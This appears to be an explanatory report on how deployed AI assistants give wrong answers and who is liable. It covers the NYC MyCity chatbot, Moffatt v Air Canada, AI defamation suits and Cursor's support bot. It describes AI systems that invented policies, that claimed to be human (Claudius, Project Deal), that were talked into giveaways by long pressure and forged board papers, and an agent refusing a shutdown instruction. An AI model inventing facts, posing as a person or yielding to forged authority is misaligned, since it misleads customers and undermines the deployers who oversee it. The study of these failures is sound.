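New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to use trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported how its answers to ordinary questions compared with the law.

The chatbot told them that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. City or state law prohibited all of this, with rare exceptions for the vouchers. Quartz reported that the chatbot cited a real city page about payroll and tips for its answer on tips. A reader who saw the link but didn't open it would have had more confidence in the false answer. When Quartz asked the same question about tenants on rental assistance, it got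 the correct answer.

An official had assured a panel that month that an error like the one in the Air Canada chatbot case "can't happen to government". Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online while staff worked on it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city added warnings to the chatbot's page telling visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it contradicted the warnings and replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

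The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, but this left it failing to answer some questions that it should have. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a city review in which 23 of 48 such questions had gone unanswered. Auditors who asked about disposing of business waste were told that the chatbot had no information, then got a detailed answer when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

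Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that the city was continuing other uses of AI and expanding some of them.

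### How often deployed assistants are wrong

The MyCity audit also shows how much an error rate depends on what the deployer counts. The city claimed over 95% accuracy, based on the number of prompts its system recorded. The auditors calculated that dividing by the number of questions asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. Negative ratings therefore made up 71% of ratings but only about 2% of questions. The city preferred the smaller figure, which is calculated as if everyone who didn't respond was satisfied.

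GOV.UK Chat has better published evidence. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. A discouraging comparison with people comes from Canada, where the Auditor General had staff phone the tax agency's contact centres with general questions between February and May 2025. CJME (2025) reports the accuracy of the answers, and Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report* reports the number of calls. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) adds a result for Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which followed fixed rules and did not use a generative model.

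| Who or what answered | Questions | Who graded the answers | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Users' questions within its scope; 1,338 reviewed in the latest pilot | The government's own subject experts and automated tools | 90% |
| MyCity chatbot, August 2025 | Users' questions | The city, with the rate recalculated by auditors | 84.8–92.7% |
| Canadian tax agency staff | Individual tax, part of a set of 167 test calls | Auditors | 17% |
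| Canadian tax agency staff | Business tax and benefits, from the same calls | Auditors | 54% |
| Charlie | Tax questions | Auditors | About a third |

Readers can't use the table to rank these services, because the questions and standards differ. GOV.UK Chat's assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, so the 10% counted as inaccurate includes many answers that covered only part of the question, as well as plainly false ones. The Canadian figures do show that an organisation shouldn't compare its assistant with a clerk who never makes mistakes.

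An accuracy rate also leaves out people who get no answer. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to those answers, about 79 in every 100 such questions got an accurate answer. The developer also assessed its own system. LITRG's independent test suggested lower accuracy on tax, but LITRG used far fewer questions and published no percentage.

Even a small error rate produces many bad answers at a government's scale. LITRG reports that the UK government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. If GOV.UK Chat handled a tenth of those calls and kept its 90% accuracy, it would give about 1,000 inaccurate or incomplete answers daily.

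General-purpose chatbots have had mixed results in tests. Full Fact found that models answered many of its questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind its more sensitive civic questions. Their recurring faults included presenting outdated information as current. Which? put 40 consumer questions to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate and unclear advice that could be costly. These results are less useful for predicting how a company's assistant will perform, because it works from a smaller set of documents and receives different questions.

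Some tests produce much higher error rates by design. In *LexAgentHallu*, between 89% and 99% of attempts contained at least one error. But Zhou and colleagues had six models try each fixed-answer question four times and kept only those that every model got wrong every time. They also counted errors anywhere in the working, even when the final answer was right. The benchmark is useful for finding out which mistakes a legal assistant makes on hard questions, but it is almost no guide to how often an ordinary client would get a wrong answer.

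A deployer's early tests can also underestimate how often a system makes errors. The UK Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum cases and another to search its policies, and both inform the staff who decide claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that later spot checks found higher error rates in the summaries than the pilot had. Between April and July, the Home Office's subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries.

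## Who is liable for a wrong answer?

People who lose money because an AI system gave a wrong answer have mostly had to rely on legal claims that are older than the technology. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over about C$880 decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which handles small disputes.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

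Moffatt bought a ticket out that day, bought a ticket back five days later, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. The tribunal treated the complaint as *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five elements in Canadian law. The organisation must owe the claimant a duty of care. Its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and the organisation must have made it carelessly. The claimant must reasonably have relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

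The duty of care was easy to establish, because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. The airline then argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In the tribunal's view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, attributes the separate-entity argument to the airline, but the phrase is the tribunal's reading of what the airline argued.

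Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. Publishing the correct rule on another page therefore did not show that the airline had been careful or make it unreasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot.

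Air Canada's last defence was that its tariff, the standard contract terms for its flights, protected it. The airline described those terms but never supplied them, and the tribunal would not accept a party's account of a contract it had not seen. This leaves open whether the right terms would have protected the airline from liability.

To calculate damages, the tribunal used Moffatt's statement that an Air Canada employee had quoted about C$380 each way over the phone, because the airline offered no other figure. It added taxes and charges, then subtracted the result from what Moffatt had paid. It awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The calculation contains two C$10 errors, one in the total paid and one in the cost of the outward flight, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tribunal's own figures give a difference of C$670.88.

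### How much the decision is worth

*Moffatt* made international news, but it does not bind any court, or even the tribunal itself in later cases. A single member decided it on written submissions. Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" and said the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed", in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list for private lawyers.

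The weakest part of the tribunal's decision is the finding of carelessness. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman regrets on his blog that the tribunal explained so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal more or less inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. Sookman suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it trained and tested the chatbot. The airline also seems not to have relied on any website terms disclaiming liability.

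The chatbot may not have used AI. Sookman's blog cites a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that it did not, and McMillan suggests that it may have given scripted replies to keywords. The tribunal's view that a company is responsible for its whole website applies equally to scripted chatbots and language models. Its finding on carelessness is harder to apply to language models. Anyone checking a script could have caught a wrong line, but a language model can still occasionally fabricate an answer after thorough testing.

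The idea that companies are responsible for their software is much better established than *Moffatt*. Sookman quotes an earlier British Columbia judgment, *Century 21 Canada v Rogers*: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

### Proving reliance and loss

If the sofa customer who heard on day 20 that she had 60 days sues the retailer under rules like those in *Moffatt*, she has to show that she would have returned the sofa in time if she had known the real limit. A message to a friend on day 21 saying "I'll send it back next month" would help her a great deal. The wrong answer made no difference if she asked out of curiosity and only decided against the colour on day 40, or if she first asked on day 40, when her right to return the sofa had already expired.

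Her loss may also be less than £900. Returning the sofa in time would have left her with £900 and no sofa. She still has the sofa, so if she can sell it for £500, she has lost £400.

Moffatt had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the answer, enquiries about the fare before travelling and a prompt application afterwards. The tribunal accepted from this conduct that Moffatt would not have taken a last-minute flight at full price. Strictly, that finding would suggest measuring the loss against not travelling, but the tribunal measured it against travelling at the bereavement fare. This is defensible because a passenger who knew the rule could have asked for the lower fare before flying.

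Customers without a screenshot may need the retailer's own transcript to prove what the assistant told them. Most wrong answers also involve sums too small to justify the trouble of a claim, even in a small claims tribunal.

### Consumer law and professional advice

Under consumer law, a customer may not have to prove that a company was careless. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and a company can break it even if it took care and did not intend to mislead anyone. The rule already covers automated systems. In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the hotel-comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers about finding the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago. A customer who wants compensation must still show that the misleading conduct caused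 a loss, which usually means showing that they relied on it.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits false or misleading information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce this itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It doesn't have to find a customer who lost money. If the retailer's assistant gives 10,000 customers the wrong returns limit, the retailer is more likely to face action from the CMA than 10,000 separate lawsuits.

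When a professional passes on an AI system's wrong answer, the client can bring an ordinary claim for professional negligence. English law expects an accountant or solicitor to show the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession, whatever software they used to draft the advice. Carelessness is often easier to prove in these claims than in a dispute about a chatbot, because a court can easily decide that a solicitor should look up a case before citing it, but may struggle to decide how much testing a retailer should have done on its chatbot.

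The client must still prove a loss. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report that contained invented references, but maintained that the report's conclusions were sound. If they were, it is hard to say what loss the references caused that the refund did not cover.

People other than the client find it harder to establish liability. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who relied on the audited accounts when buying its shares.

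### Wrong advice from a public body

Someone who follows wrong official advice may have no remedy. The leading American case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder, asked navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule and form. He took on extra work, went over the new limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

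The Supreme Court refused to order payment. Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and an official's mistake cannot change what Congress has provided. The court also feared that agencies would give the public less information if they had to pay for their errors. This concern is serious, especially for a service that answers thousands of questions a day, but refusing payment puts the whole loss on a person who sensibly asked. Richmond would have struggled to sue for negligence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation.

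New York's highest court took a similar position on city agencies in *Schorr v. New York City Department of Housing Preservation and Development* (2008). It held that a person generally cannot use an agency's earlier conduct to stop it from carrying out its statutory duties. A café owner who kept part of the staff's tips on the MyCity chatbot's advice would therefore have had a weak defence against the city. The workers could still have claimed their tips, because the chatbot's mistake did not change their legal right to them.

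English law is somewhat more generous. Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, a court can sometimes hold a public body to what it has told someone. But the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a test from the tax case *MFK Underwriting*, and taxpayers must have disclosed all relevant facts. Both conditions are a problem for users of GOV.UK Chat. The answer that LITRG got about the winter fuel payment opened with a plain "No", but its advice to check the threshold was a qualification. A pensioner who didn't mention other income would also have left out a relevant fact, probably without knowing it was relevant.

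Courts rarely hold a public body to a statement that contradicts an Act of Parliament. Claimants normally have to apply within three months for judicial review, a procedure for challenging official decisions, and winning does not automatically bring compensation.

Negligence claims against English public bodies sometimes succeed. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1997), a council officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive kitchen works that the law did not require. The Court of Appeal held the council liable. The officer had dealt with the owners directly and threatened to close their business if they did not comply. General guidance that a chatbot gives to any visitor is a much weaker basis for a duty of care.

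### False statements about other people

A wrong answer can also harm somebody who never used the system. A person whose reputation is damaged by a false statement may be able to sue for defamation, and since 2025 courts in the United States and Germany have started to decide such claims about AI output. In most of these cases the defendant runs a public chatbot or search engine and built the model itself. A retailer that pays for mistakes made by a vendor's assistant would also have to find out whether it can recover the money from the vendor.

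In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that it was false. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

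- Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown negligence. As a public figure he also needed to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

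On negligence, the Georgia court reasoned differently from the tribunal in *Moffatt*. It refused to infer carelessness from the fact that OpenAI knew its model made mistakes, because that would make the company liable for every error however hard it tried to prevent them. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he had none. An internet court in Hangzhou, China, also required fault in a case about a chatbot's wrong answer. The Georgia court's approach is more careful than the *Moffatt* tribunal's, but it makes negligence hard to prove for claimants who can't see how the company built or tested its system. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also points out that if the standard is what the industry normally does, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own.

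In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar contractor alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and the company sued in March 2025. It alleges that one customer ended a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, and it puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's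 state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No court has yet decided whether Google defamed the company.

The most recent American ruling is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which the Delaware Superior Court issued on 24 July. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He says he had already complained to Google's legal department. The court refused to dismiss the case, so the parties will now gather evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta.

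At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, which helped Starbuck greatly. He alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its figures. The court let the allegation stand for now, but the figure would be very weak evidence at trial, because models are prone to fabricating precise numbers with no source. His complaints to Google are more promising. If he can show that the responsible staff knew about the statements and left them uncorrected, he will have evidence of actual malice, which Walters lacked.

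### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction concerning a Google AI Overview (LG München I, 2026). The overview appeared in response to a search for the publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. It began with "Yes" and linked the company to subscription traps. Its first source, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher.

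Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation, as German law provides for ordinary search results. The court disagreed. It held that the overview consisted of Google's own statements, because it evaluated the results in its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court added that limiting Google's liability would leave a gap in protection, since the publisher could hardly sue the linked websites over claims they had never made.

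Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The publisher did not have to prove fault, because German law doesn't require it for an order to stop making a statement, but it would normally have to prove intent or negligence to get damages. The injunction is also provisional, and TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* cites a Reuters report that Google plans to appeal.

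Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trade-mark case. Google's AI Overviews had named cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the overviews largely stayed within the search results and backed each statement with a link, so the court did not treat them as Google's own commercial communication. The decisions apply different areas of law and may well be compatible. They suggest that a provider takes on more risk the further its summary departs from its sources, which is also when fabrication is most likely.

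English courts have yet to settle how defamation law applies to AI output. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects claimants to have difficulty proving the serious harm to reputation that the Defamation Act 2013 requires. Chatbots give different answers to different people, and a false statement seen by one sceptical user may have done little damage. Wolf River's allegations would be a better test of this requirement because they involve named contracts and customers who believed what they read.

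### How far disclaimers help

A disclaimer can protect an organisation either as a contract term that limits liability or as a warning that makes it unreasonable to trust the answer.

Contract terms can't exclude every claim. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers and stops traders from excluding their duty to provide services with reasonable care and skill. The terms a user accepts also can't remove the claim of a person or company the answer was about, such as Walters or Wolf River, who never agreed to those terms.

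Warnings have had mixed results in court. They helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but so did the fact that the reader already distrusted ChatGPT and soon saw that the answer was false. According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if such warnings were enough by themselves. The Delaware court would not consider Google's warnings until it had evidence of their wording, how prominent they were and who saw them. It also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

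In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. The overview gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

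Any deployer would find that last argument awkward to make. The furniture retailer put an assistant on its website so that customers would not have to read the returns policy, which weakens any claim that the sofa customer should have read it. Tedone expects general warnings to lose force as people come to trust AI systems more.

A specific warning next to the answer is more likely to work than a general one such as "This assistant can make mistakes". If the warning read "Your return date is on your receipt, and that date applies", the customer would know where to look and which source prevails. Her reliance on the 60-day answer would then be harder to defend, and she might also return the sofa by day 30.

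## What goes wrong when AI speaks for an organisation?

If a chatbot tells a café owner that he can keep his staff's tips, he can look up the law. Customers have a harder time checking what a company's assistant says about the company's own rules, because the company can change them. If the furniture retailer's assistant announces a new returns limit and the website gives a different one, a customer may reasonably conclude that the website is out of date.

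An assistant that speaks for an organisation can announce a policy that doesn't exist, give in to a customer who presses for a concession, bargain badly, or leave people thinking they are dealing with an employee. The company behind the coding assistant Cursor had two of these problems in a single email.

### Cursor's one-device policy

In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched computers, a nuisance for programmers who work on several. One user contacted customer support and got a reply from "Sam". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

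There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and users began talking about cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and blamed a "front-line AI support bot". He later traced the logouts to a security update. The company fixed the fault, refunded affected users and started labelling support replies written by AI.

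It is unclear how many customers Cursor lost. Goldman mentions reports of cancellations, eWeek mentions only threats to cancel, and neither gives a number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* includes a New York Times article saying the bot had told several customers about the policy, not just one.

Like other fabrications, the policy was plausible, but it also explained something that was really happening. A user who doubted Sam could have logged in on a second computer, and the bug would have seemed to confirm the policy.

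Disputes like the one over Air Canada's chatbot arise because a customer wants the company to honour what its assistant said. Cursor's assistant invented a restriction, which customers wanted the company to drop. An invented restriction gives customers nothing to enforce, so they are more likely to leave than to sue, and the company may never find out why. Cursor found out quickly because its customers were programmers who discussed the problem publicly.

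### Mistaken for an employee

Sam's email had a human name on it and no sign that software had written it. Some users complained about that as well as about the policy. People may give more weight to a message from an employee, who could have asked a colleague about a new rule before announcing it. A label saying that AI wrote the message gives readers a reason to doubt it, though they can't tell from the label which sentence is false. Whether the law requires a label depends on the country.

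Even if the deployer adds a label, the model may still claim to be a person. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, the AI testing company that helped set up the shop. It then said it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not establish what set this off.

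A milder case occurred in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. One agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Nobody was likely to believe either story, because the customers and traders were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with Claude. A member of the public who heard about the house move would not have known that.

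### Talked into a concession

In the best-known early case, in December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. A visitor got it to agree with whatever customers said, then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, an SUV that usually costs more than $50,000. The assistant accepted and called the offer legally binding. The dealership did not sell the car at that price, and the assistant soon went offline.

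The visitor was joking and the assistant could not sell a car, but Claudius could change the prices at the shop's checkout. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

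Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Willingness to help is useful when answering questions, but a shop assistant sometimes has to refuse what a customer asks for.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which generally made the prices higher and the delivery times longer, but both more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes, and the shop largely stopped having weeks when it lost money.

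Anthropic also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A retailer that adds a second AI system to approve refunds could have the same problem.

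These figures can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several at once and its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

### The journalists' trials

A newsroom provided fresher opponents. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its office for three weeks, and To Vima carried the paper's account. The first version used the older model and held out while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it to adopt a new identity and hold a free-for-all, and another cited a fake company rule to make it stop charging altogether. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which it gave away. It had started with $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, and ended up more than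 $1,000 in the red. (The newspaper returned the PlayStation.)

After a week Anthropic brought in the newer model and the AI manager. They refused to cut prices until a journalist produced forged board papers suspending the manager's powers and all profit-making sales. Both systems accepted the papers, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals and limits because the conversation had grown so long. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the models its ordinary customers use.

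The more people try to talk an assistant into a concession, the more likely it is that at least one will succeed. If each of 70 people independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. On a public website, thousands of people could try, and the first to succeed can tell the rest how to do it.

Forgery was less successful by June 2026, when about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand over to a person. An agent that judges authority only from what people write to it may have as much trouble recognising genuine orders as forged ones. Vendo's failures were mostly clerical. Handling dozens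 of requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the event.

One rejected letter is weak evidence that newer agents resist forgery, and agents can lose track of company policy without anyone deceiving them. Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the rules it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The shop opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, so generosity towards customers was probably not the main cause of the loss.

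A minimum price in the checkout software would have kept the newspaper's snacks at a profitable price, no matter what documents the journalists forged, but Claudius could still have promised a lower price in the chat.

### Testing whether assistants keep to policy

Trials like these are hard to compare because the customers try different things each time. *τ-bench*, the simulated shop and airline from earlier, gives every model the same requests and written policy. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that when the AI company Sierra launched it in June 2024, the best of 12 models succeeded in less than half of the tasks. By 2026, according to Sierra, leading models routinely passed 80% on the first attempt in the airline, shop and telecoms tests.

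Success on the first attempt is weak evidence of reliability, so Sierra also reports *pass^k*, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly on all of *k* separate attempts. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of handling any request correctly and its failures are random. Its chance of getting the same request right four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its chance of doing so eight times is about 43%. Another assistant might always handle nine kinds of request correctly and always fail on a tenth. It also scores 90% on the first attempt, and its score stays there however often the test is repeated. Its deployer can send the tenth kind of request to staff, but when failures are random, a deployer can't know which requests to send.

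In Sierra's harder test, τ-Knowledge, the model must search a collection of documents for the rules before acting on them. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would have passed only about 0.4% on all four (0.255⁴), so it must have been fairly dependable on a small group of tasks. Giving it the relevant documents raised the first-attempt score only to about 40%, so most of the failures did not come from the search. Later in 2026 the four-attempt score had more than doubled, according to ZenML, but leading models still failed about 60% of tasks.

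Sierra found that voice agents did worse than text agents, often because they misheard a name or email address while checking the caller's identity and could not recover.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of 26 airline tasks. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

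The most recent models broke far fewer of the rules that Rabanser and colleagues checked than earlier models did. These rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. However, an AI model did the checking, and the sample of 26 tasks was small.

The sample was small because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that some answer keys required the assistant to cancel flights in breach of the policy. A model that followed the policy lost marks on those tasks, so older scores on the full set understate how well models complied.

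An assistant's statements are harder to grade than its actions. The original test compares the customer database with the correct result at the end of each conversation. An assistant that promises a forbidden refund but never pays it can pass, because the database is still correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how the test's successor, *τ²-Bench*, also checks certain statements, but someone has to specify in advance which ones.

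People also disagree about what counts as following a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human markers gave the same verdict on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. Labelling every case "compliant" matched the human labels better than any of the automated methods did, and the strongest AI judge did much worse when given the policy document. The paper proposes turning each clause of the policy into a separate check. This suits precise rules, such as "no refunds after 30 days", much better than vague ones, such as "be flexible with loyal customers".

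### Bad bargains

Claudius could also fail by not accepting a good offer. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It had no rule requiring it to accept. A negotiator has to recognise a good offer, conceal the worst terms it would accept, and know when to stop negotiating.

Large companies already use AI to speak for them. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

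In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another over the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The seller was given an estimated wholesale cost and told not to sell below it. The buyer was given a budget and was not supposed to exceed it or reveal it unnecessarily. The researchers used 50 products and five budgets, some of them deliberately too low for any acceptable deal, and capped each negotiation at 30 rounds.

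They then compared weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test. The price changes below are relative to deals with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides.

| Model | Price when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% lower | 2% higher | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% lower | 2% higher | 11.76% | 7.91% |
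| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% lower | 1% higher | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Baseline | Baseline | 1.69% | 0.50% |

A price cut reduces a seller's profit by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. If our retailer buys a sofa for £600 and sells it for £900, a 14% price cut costs it £126, which is 42% of its £300 margin.

The comparison rests on only 39 combinations of product and budget where every pairing reached a deal. The average price was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect property sales. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Their mistakes are still informative, particularly the way buyers overpaid. Some revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then accepted an offer close to it and above the listed retail price. Even when they didn't overpay, buyers with larger budgets tended to settle sooner and get smaller discounts. If a company tells its purchasing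 agent the most it can spend, the agent may stop bargaining sooner.

Project Deal had newer models trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then traded without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were honoured. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

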